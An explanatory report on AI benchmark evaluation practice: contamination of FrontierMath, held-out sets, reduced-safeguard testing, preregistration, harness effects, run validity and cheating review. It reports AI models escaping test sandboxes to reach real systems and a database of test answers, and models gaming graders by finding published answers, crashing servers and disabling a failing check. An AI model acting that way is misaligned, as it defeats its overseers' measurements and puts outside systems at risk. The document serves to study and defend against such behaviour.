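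In January 2025, Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, apart from a held-out set that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Its agreement had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

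Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help, because it was unclear how anyone could check compliance. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running the benchmark on many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score. A developer learns far less from a benchmark when an outside evaluator runs it only on the finished model.

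None of this proves that o3's score was false. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported it accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

That set was to have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Romer thought this fixed almost nothing, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay the same mathematicians or others to solve them too. He is right that withholding the solutions could not prove OpenAI's good faith, which was the point in dispute. It was still useful, because much contamination is accidental, and OpenAI could not accidentally train on solutions it did not have.

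Epoch later added Tier 4, a harder set with 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of these with their solutions, while Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237.

This split lets Epoch AI look for signs of an unfair advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is reassuring, but only weak evidence, because Tiers 1–3 have just 53 held-out problems. A gap there would need to be about 15 points to be significant by the usual test, so Epoch AI could easily miss a real advantage of ten points.

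Epoch also can't use held-out problems to find out how OpenAI used its copy of the benchmark before it announced o3, or to give OpenAI's competitors the same access. The 20 problems that Epoch holds back still pass through OpenAI's servers when Epoch tests a model that runs there. In one comparison, Epoch had to enter its questions in the companies' ordinary web apps because the models were not yet available any other way.

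Disclosure has since improved. Epoch AI's web page for the corrected edition of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has made 12 of the 338 problems public and reports scores on the private ones unless it says otherwise. With this information in December 2024, readers could have judged OpenAI's claim for themselves.

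### When is a held-out set used up?

Even a score alone reveals information about the answers. Suppose a developer has 100 yes-or-no questions without the answers and may submit as often as it likes. It submits a guess for every question, then changes the first guess and submits again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can work out the whole answer key in about 100 submissions.

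If a developer tests several versions of its model on held-out questions and keeps the one with the highest score, luck will inflate the result, just as it does when a tester reports the best of several prompts. An evaluator should therefore limit the number of submissions and report how many there were.

ARC Prize looks for signs that its semi-private tasks have leaked by comparing scores on them with scores on its public tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so models should score higher on them, and a narrowing gap may mean a leak. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap instead. ARC Prize accepts a new score from an open-source entry only if the two results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks tight, because four tasks in a set of 120 are worth 3.3 points, so chance alone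 could push an honest entry over it. The check would also miss a leak that raised both scores equally.

A held-out set is used up when a high score on it is no longer good evidence that the model can solve new problems of the same kind. ARC Prize expects this to happen and releases a new version of its test roughly once a year. Evaluators can also plan for it by stating in advance in their protocol what will retire a set, such as its solutions being published or submissions reaching a maximum number. Retired tasks can still be used in the development set.

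Another approach is to use problems that have no answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. There are no answers to steal until someone solves one. But few subjects offer such problems, and a model that solves none of them may still be very capable.

### Why do testers want a model without its safeguards?

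Claude Fable 5 was the public version of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic screened each prompt with classifiers, programs that flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. A flagged prompt was either refused or sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the tester had connected to Fable 5. On flagged prompts, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic, and elsewhere its scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5. Someone who tested only the public version would have learned least about the new model in the fields where it might be most dangerous.

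Refusals can change a model's scores greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, so neither score measures what the underlying model knows.

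The AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version they plan to release. Testing both versions separates what the model can do from how well its safeguards restrain it. The institute also wants to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks).

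The Batch objects that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't reach. That is true unless someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards, and a risk assessment has to consider both cases. But a customer deciding what to buy needs the score with the classifiers on, so evaluators should report which version they tested.

Models with reduced safeguards need more protection than released products. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could misuse one or an outside attacker could get hold of it. In July 2026, OpenAI models running without guardrails escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test they were taking. The AI Security Institute adds that evaluators' work may produce a system more dangerous than the one they received.

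The Institute described the security measures for all its testing in an early account from before February 2025. It divides staff into groups with named members and gives each group only the access it needs. It uses code names for each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing. Security specialists regularly try to break into its systems. For a reduced-safeguard model, a protocol should also set a date when access ends, require a sandbox with no open route to the internet and, where possible, leave the weights with the developer.

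Logging is harder to agree on. The Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, but a company that gives outsiders access to a dangerous model has good reason to want records in case someone misuses it or steals a password. As a compromise, the company could record who used the model, when and how heavily, while the evaluator keeps the prompts and outputs, which investigators could open after an incident.

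### If the data are secret, how can anyone check the result?

Outsiders who can't see the questions or transcripts can't tell whether the questions were sound or the scoring was right. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems until the 2026 correction, and more readers might have found the errors sooner.

Published transcripts have already helped people catch mistakes. The coding benchmark SWE-bench hosts logs of the entries on its leaderboard. After people discovered that models could find solutions in a project's edit history, anyone could check the logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while its own version allowed it.

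CAISI answers the objection by proposing that evaluators share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest as a held-out set. If evaluators can't share any transcripts, because of commercial secrecy or a private benchmark, CAISI suggests that they could publish their settings and explain how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating and other problems.

The subset is convincing only if the evaluator does not choose it by hand. It would be better to select it at random after the runs have finished, and an outsider could do this. Even a small sample will usually reveal common faults. If 5% of transcripts contain a scoring error, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one transcript in 500 has a fault, a sample of that size will include one about 11% of the time. The evaluator then has to remove the shared tasks from the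 held-out set, so this kind of checking uses up questions.

If an evaluator publishes only its settings and review method, an expert can tell whether two scores are comparable, but not whether the evaluator followed its own procedure. When transcripts are too hazardous to release even in part, the evaluator could let an independent specialist read a random sample on its premises and publish a verdict.

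The table below is a synthesis of these schemes and arguments, and does not describe any one organisation's rules.

| Tier | Who holds it | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, solutions and sample transcripts | Anyone | Learning the format, building tools, checking the scoring |
| Development set | Evaluators and the developer's elicitation staff | Improving prompts and tools before the test |
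| Semi-private held-out set | The evaluator; the tasks also pass through the developer's servers under a no-retention agreement | Comparing commercial models, with a limit on submissions |
| Private held-out set and its solutions | Named staff of the evaluator, on its own machines | Final measurement, and checking whether other sets have leaked |
| Full transcripts | Named reviewers; the developer gets extracts about faults | Finding bugs, refusals and cheating; random samples for outside checks |
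| Reduced-safeguard model | Named testers until a fixed date; the developer keeps the weights where possible | Testing dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards |

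## What must be written down and checked before a run starts?

Once an organisation has decided who will run a test and who may see its material, the test's owner can write the protocol and must finish it before the first run that counts.

Official guidance on what to include is new and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST presented a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described its practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science drew on the draft in its July guidance, which still links to that first version. The Network formally excludes tests of AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) from its guidance but notes that many of the practices apply to them too.

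### What does a protocol fix?

A protocol should specify at least eleven things, illustrated here with a fictional company and invented figures. The company is about to release a model that is good at programming. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can break into ordinary business servers at least 60% of the time. The company's evaluation team writes the following protocol.

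| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model's success rate on this kind of task is below the 60% line |
| Model version | The release candidate saved on a named date, with reduced safeguards and the highest reasoning effort |
| Harness | One numbered version, including what the model can remember between steps |
| Tools | A command line, a file editor and a listed set of security programs, with no internet access |
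| Tasks | 20 held-out tasks, each with a dummy server and a hidden file to retrieve |
| Attempts | Five per task, which makes 100 runs |
| Budget | Two hours and two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the model has retrieved the file, and a reviewer checks how it did so |
| Exclusions | Only runs with a fault on a list written in advance |
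| Stopping rule | The team completes all 100 runs, and nobody sees the total before the last one ends |
| Analysis | The average of the 20 task success rates, with a 95% interval that treats tasks as the independent units |

The team adds a decision rule that lets it call the model "below the line" only if the whole 95% interval is under 60%. A 95% interval is a range around the measured score, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If any part of the range reaches 60%, the company must add the stronger safeguards, even if the measured score is below 60%.

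The claim is deliberately narrow, so a low score would show only that the model succeeds less than 60% of the time on tasks like these, with these tools and two hours to work. It would not show that the model can't hack. The Network also asks evaluators to acknowledge what their test doesn't cover.

Repeating each task five times helps to show whether a model fails consistently or only some of the time. For example, two models trying to break into 20 servers could both succeed in 60% of attempts. The first might break into the same 12 servers every time and never into the other eight, while the second breaks into each of the 20 three times out of five. An attacker who could keep trying would get into 12 servers with the first model and all 20 with the second. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft treats the number of attempts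 mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times in their own work, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

The wording of a task and the choice of permitted answers can also decide the result. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had one model play a text adventure and declare at the end whether it had completed its quest, while the game's software recorded the correct answer. When the only permitted answers were "complete" and "unreachable", the model made one of these firm claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder also allowed "incomplete", the model made a firm claim in 7 of 40 games on the same four maps. In another comparison, adding one sentence that explained how to win cut false claims from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. The same model could have supported either an alarming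 report on AI honesty or a reassuring one. Bronder tested a single set-up and does not claim that effects of this size would appear elsewhere.

The protocol needs to name the host and the settings as well as the exact model. The Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with different memory limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation between runs. The team should also check that the model's scores on a few practice tasks roughly match published ones.

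Published results rarely include this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) write that, without such details, readers cannot tell why two papers give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The cause could be the harness, the settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the scoring program.

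Better reporting would solve only part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a framework with a separate category for work done before a test, including the protocol, the scoring, the held-out tasks and pilot runs. But their public database relies on linked preregistrations for commitments made before a run, because such decisions often leave no trace in published results. Readers can therefore learn from a completed card which settings the testers used, but not whether they chose them before seeing any scores.

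### How much difference does the harness make?

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work.

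The two scores also differ in reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% at the "max" setting and the 99.9% at "high". But in the full results, the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
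| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At max reasoning effort, changing the harness raises the score by about 36 points. Going from no reasoning effort to max adds 27.5 points under the Standard harness but only 1.9 under the Provider Adapter. A protocol that fixed only one of these settings would still leave testers a wide choice of scores. If a company had set a threshold of 60% and used the Standard harness, Astra would have scored just above it at max effort and below it at high effort.

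OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that its version better reflects how people use its models.

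OpenAI ran that comparison itself and benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels. The Network's guidance allows both approaches. It says evaluators should always score models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. The company in the invented test wants to know what an attacker could do with its model, so it should use the strongest harness it can build.

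Without the labels, people soon compared the wrong numbers. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia.

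Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of its figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. Sol's score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, because the new figure used a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old figure. An evaluation specialist at Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, harness and grading are still changing. That may be an innocent explanation, but it also means that some companies publish scores before they have settled what they are measuring.

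### Does a fixed plan miss what the model can do?

A reasonable objection to fixing everything in advance is that testers often learn how to get good work out of a model only by trying things. A team that commits to a prompt on the first day may record a low score for a model that would have done better with a different prompt.

Testers can avoid most of this problem by exploring on the development set and finalising the plan before they use the held-out set. The Network recommends a finer split into three separate sets: an exploratory set of two to five tasks for observing how the model behaves, a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks for improving the prompts and settings, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in each set matters more than its share.

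The invented company starts with 80 tasks. It uses three for exploration and 57 for tuning, and holds back 20. During the first weeks its engineers may change anything they like about the harness. They record each set-up they try, including those they abandon, with the reason and the effect on the score. They also label every log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody can later present a good practice run as part of the result. When they finish, they write the winning set-up into the protocol, and from then on nobody may improve it.

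The protocol should also state how much tuning the engineers must do, so that a team hoping for a low score can't stop early. The company might require three weeks of work by two engineers before a second team tries to beat their result.

The objection still partly holds, because the held-out tasks may need a tool that none of the tuning tasks did. The team would discover this only when the final runs begin, and would then have to choose between running an unfair test and changing the protocol after seeing some results. Trial runs make this less likely. The Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs to check that the software works and the logs are complete, then alternate between small and larger runs until they trust the set-up.

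### Why register the plan before the model arrives?

Preregistration lets outsiders check that the plan came before the results. The Network considers it best practice. Under its demanding standard, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up access to the model. Drafting the report early is useful because the team has to decide, before it knows the score, what it would write if the score were high, low or unclear.

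Preregistration works in medicine or psychology because researchers register their plans before the data exist. With a language model, researchers can get data in seconds, so a dishonest researcher could try 50 prompts in private, pick the one that gives the desired answer and then "preregister" it. This resembles p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

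*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers run their final analysis on a model released after they register their method. They develop the method on current models, then register it with a list of the kinds of future model that would qualify, and use the first qualifying model to come out. This can reduce p-hacking because a prompt that pushes one model towards a false answer may not work on the next.

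Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In the first, models sorted 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-generated. The correct share of AI-generated reviews was zero, because the reviews were older than the first widely available chatbots. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged whether a person had eaten fewer calories on the second day. The correct answer was yes for about half the pairs, because nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate. The researchers counted a set-up as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or found fewer calories on the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

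The researchers first tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompts and settings, on 14 models. They registered their rules on 25 March 2026 and then tested six newer models. Across all 20 models, 17 of the 23 hacks (74%) that worked on one model for the reviews failed on the next, as did 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. The preregistered test used only the first new model, Grok 4.20, where six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed. The tests on the other five models were exploratory.

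Many of the 44 hacks in the diary study may have been luck, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. A lucky result would fail to recur on a fresh test about 69% of the time, which is close to the measured 73%. The study therefore does not show that deliberate tricks usually fail on the next model. It still supports preregistered fresh tests, because they remove lucky results as well as dishonest ones.

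Preregistration also can't prevent errors that are specific to a new model. In four cases, a configuration that had stayed under the threshold for a false result on the previous model crossed it on Grok 4.20. A researcher who had honestly registered one of these configurations would have published a false result.

The proposal is for researchers who use language models to sort or label data. They can wait for the next model, and the median wait was only 10.3 days. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has to test that model, but it can register its plan before the training team hands over the release candidate. This probably protects less, because the final version may closely resemble earlier versions that the company's testers have already tried. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, the method still blocked at least half of the hacks, though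 the samples were small.

A company that doesn't want to publish a plan describing its secret tasks can instead publish the plan's hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the plan would give a different hash, so an auditor who later receives the plan can confirm that it is the one the company registered.

### How can a team freeze the files?

A registered plan describes what should happen, but the software may do something else. An engineer might fix a small bug in the scoring program on the third day without realising that this changes the results. Hashes can also catch this kind of mistake, and the invented company uses them in four steps:

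1. The team puts the harness, tasks, prompts, scoring program, list of exclusions and analysis program in one folder.
2. A program calculates the hash of each file and saves them all in a dated list, called a manifest.
3. Before each run, the software that launches the test calculates the hashes again. If any of them differs from the manifest, it refuses to start.
4. The transcript of each run records which manifest was in force.

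Bronder did something similar with ordinary software tools in the text-adventure study. Each log recorded the exact version of the code the run used and whether it included changes that had not been saved as a new version. For the second series of games, Bronder saved the decision rules 18 seconds before the run began, and according to the log, the run used that version unchanged.

The logs also show that one side experiment ran with unsaved changes, probably to a program for reading the results, which Bronder disclosed. They also show that the rules for the first series date from after its run had started, although Bronder says nobody had read any of the results by then. Under the study's own rules, an unreported departure from the plan would have invalidated the whole series. Researchers can alter the dates in their own code history, so Bronder argues that the best evidence is the logs,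 which would take hours of computing to fake. The next series will also use timestamps from outside services.

A team should check that its tasks work before it freezes them. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents in software that changes while they work. In one task, a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has read the original location. Before any agent starts, EnvOS checks that the change happens once and at the right moment, and that the information available to the agent will be correct. A simple scripted program has to complete the task, which proves that the task is possible, and deliberately flawed programs have to fail it. EnvOS also tests whether the scoring program can tell correct results from corrupted ones. A task does not pass if any check is inconclusive.

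Kadu and colleagues only then fix the tasks, the number of actions allowed, the conditions for a valid run and the analysis. A numbered manifest links each task to its starting state, the planned change and the scoring program. When they gave their system 39 records from an outside source that contained deliberate errors, it caught 25, while simple checks of the logs caught four.

EnvOS and Bronder's study are research examples from small teams and do not show what large AI developers do. Freezing also has limits for any team. The launch software will run a badly designed scoring program if nobody has edited it. A model on another company's servers can also change while the test files stay the same. To detect this, a team can run the same few practice tasks at the start and end of the test. Bronder used the same four games in both series for this purpose.

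### What extra checks does a hacking test need?

A hacking test needs further conditions to protect people outside it. In August 2026, after Claude models reached real computer systems during outside tests, Anthropic set conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that these tests are unusually risky because they reward a model for persisting and finding ways round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic says it follows the same conditions in its own tests.

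Anthropic requires testers to run the model in a secure sandbox that by default has no internet access and can connect only to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment, so a single wrong setting could expose real systems. It also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report anything it finds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

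Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, an agent will often look for another way to finish, which makes it more likely to do something outside the test. Impossible tasks also distort the score. If one of the invented company's 20 tasks were broken and the model succeeded 62% of the time on the other 19, its measured score would be 58.9%, which would wrongly put it below the line.

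Every prompt must include instructions that set out which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic prefers "You should not access the internet" to "You do not have internet access", because the second is a claim about the test environment and may be wrong. An instruction still applies if somebody has made a mistake with the settings. In the earlier incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. The invented company needs to freeze the wording of these instructions along with the rest of the prompt, because a model that is more cautious about breaking the rules may also put in less effort.

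Finally, testers have to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works. The monitor, which can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules, receives a description of what the test allows. If the model goes outside those limits, the monitor has to alert a person and end the run. Anthropic previously watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

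A monitor that ends runs can skew the score just as an observer who halts them can, so the invented company has to decide before the first run how to count the runs its monitor ends.

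## When does a run count, and what happens to one that does not?

A run counts if it meets the protocol's conditions, whatever the model scores. If the model in the invented hacking test spends its full two hours without getting into the server, the run is valid and the model has failed. If a faulty disk crashes the server after ten minutes, the run is invalid, even if the model was doing well. Testers should decide whether a run is valid before they consider whether the model succeeded. Otherwise they will tend to look harder for faults in runs whose results they dislike.

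Evaluators also need to find out what caused a problem before deciding whether a run counts. Running out of time is a valid failure only if the harness applied the right limit. METR classes a run cut short by an incorrect limit as a bug. If a model crashes a server by attacking it, the crash is part of the model's performance and the run should count, so someone has to check the logs before excluding a run because the server crashed.

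Excluding runs that a safety monitor ends would skew the score, as would excluding runs that an observer halts. The invented company decides to list monitor-ended runs separately and calculate its score twice, once counting them as successes and once as failures. Its monitor doesn't end any runs in this test.

### Which failures should count against the model?

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation were an early attempt to sort failures by cause. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after moderate further work on its prompts, tools and training, without doing all that work first. Someone who stole the model, or a determined user, could quickly remove some of its weaknesses, so METR does not want those weaknesses to lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities.

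| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | It has little to do with underlying ability, and one small fix would work on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Repair it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
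| Trade-off | It has an easy fix for this task that might cause problems on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

Failures caused by bugs are always spurious, including bugs in the task itself, such as when a model gets no credit for a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous instructions. The model's own habits are harder to judge. METR treats a habit as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, a language model could learn to identify it reliably, and the mistakes mostly go in the same direction. For example, a little training could probably stop a model from always giving up early with plenty of its budget left, whereas a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need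 has a real weakness.

Engineers start with the development set, where they have to remove all spurious failures. They then have to deal with every other major type of failure, or with just the five most important if new types keep appearing. On the held-out set, they can handle a spurious failure by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, by patching the fault and letting the model continue from that point, or by counting the run as a success.

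These options can produce different scores. Suppose a bug stops ten runs of a task that the model would normally solve half the time. Rerunning them would add about five successes, while counting them as successes would add ten. Counting them as successes is quick, and it is the cautious choice in a test of dangerous abilities, but it would inflate the model's score on a coding benchmark. Letting the model continue once the fault is fixed saves time on a long task, but the person who fixes it may give the model a hint.

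METR also warns testers not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and regards a much lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. Excluding or repeating a failed run cannot reduce the success rate, so a fall means someone has removed successes. The warning assumes that the developer wants a low score. On a coding benchmark, where the developer wants a high one, a large rise should arouse suspicion.

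Testers sometimes need to remove successes too, because a bug can let a wrong answer pass. METR sets stricter conditions for this. It recommends changing and rerunning a task the model passed only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if people who try it again find it much easier than the original human results suggested. To exclude a task because the model has memorised the answer, testers need more than an unusually high score. They need specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from an existing solution.

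An outsider can check much of this from the transcripts by confirming that every failed run has an explanation and that the failure is of a kind the testers may leave alone. But when METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct in practice. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

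METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR currently runs its evaluations. Staff first adjust the harness to fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each held-out task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. These would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but staff often have to restart runs because the software breaks or tasks need repair, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers check those runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

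This process keeps the 2024 idea of fixing what is easy to fix before the real test. But METR's description no longer mentions counting spurious failures as successes, and most of the review it describes is about successes that may not be genuine.

### How many runs may a team replace?

Rerunning faulty runs is reasonable, but a team with unlimited reruns can keep finding faults until the score improves. Kadu and colleagues limited reruns in advance for their EnvOS experiments, in which a record changes while an AI agent is working. They could replace a run if the company hosting the model rejected the request, or if the model never received information that the test was supposed to give it. They allowed two replacements per cell (one task under one condition) and six per block (the whole series for one model in one application). A model that used up its permitted actions, 48 in a clinic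 booking task and 40 in an insurance task, had failed and was not rerun.

A limit on replacement runs also shows when the test set-up is too unreliable. If a series needs a seventh replacement, the team should probably stop and repair its software. When Kadu and colleagues' clinic series for Claude Sonnet 5 reached its cut-off date with only 21 of 51 planned runs counted, they reported it as incomplete and refused to draw conclusions from it.

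In both applications, the record changes only after the agent has opened the page showing the original value and gone on to the next stage. In the insurance task, Kadu and colleagues counted runs that never got that far as failures. In the clinic task, they replaced such runs because the event they wanted to study had not happened.

How a team treats runs in which the change never occurs can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose an agent triggers the change in eight of ten runs and handles it correctly in six. Its success rate is 60% if the other two runs count as failures, and about 75% if the team replaces them with runs in which the change occurs. The higher figure measures how well the agent handles the change, while the lower one is closer to how often it completes the task. Both are defensible, but a team that chose between them after seeing the results could raise its reported rate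 by about 15 points. Kadu and colleagues registered their choice for each application before seeing any results.

Decisions about validity can also be wrong. In its outside test, EnvOS missed some corrupted records and rejected three of 16 sound ones, although Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers. During development, they also found 11 defects in their own system, seven of them after the faulty code had already scored a run. A team should therefore keep the records of excluded runs so that it can restore any it later finds were excluded by mistake.

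### When is a success cheating?

A run can meet every technical condition and still mislead, because the model may pass without using the ability being tested. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

This definition of cheating depends on the evaluator's intention, not the model's. According to CAISI's *Background*, a model can cheat without breaking any explicit rule, and reviewers do not have to decide whether it should have known better. A score that depends on a loophole is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. Counting such scores also disadvantages models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

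Under this definition, reviewers don't have to guess what a model understood, but evaluators can call any unwelcome success unintended. Evaluators can limit this problem by writing down beforehand which routes to success they will accept. This is especially important in a hacking test, where a model that breaks in through a previously unknown weakness has arguably shown the ability being tested, but one that finds the answer in a stray file has not.

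CAISI searched the logs of its earlier tests for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. GPT-5 and o3 did this on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by finding published answers online. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit a particular known weakness, CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini disabled a failing check.

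Successful cheating was fairly rare. Hamin and Edelman report rates from 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and type of cheating, with the highest on CVE-Bench. People confirmed every case, but the rates are minimums because the search may have missed others. Several models exploited the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks, so repairing a few tasks could prevent much of the cheating.

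Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. These runs need no special scoring rule, because the model failed anyway, but they are worth reporting as evidence of how a model behaves when it gets stuck.

### How do reviewers find it?

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it gave each one to three language models. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewer model received the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It then rated its confidence that the tested model had cheated from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the three ratings and reported cases with an average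 of at least 5.

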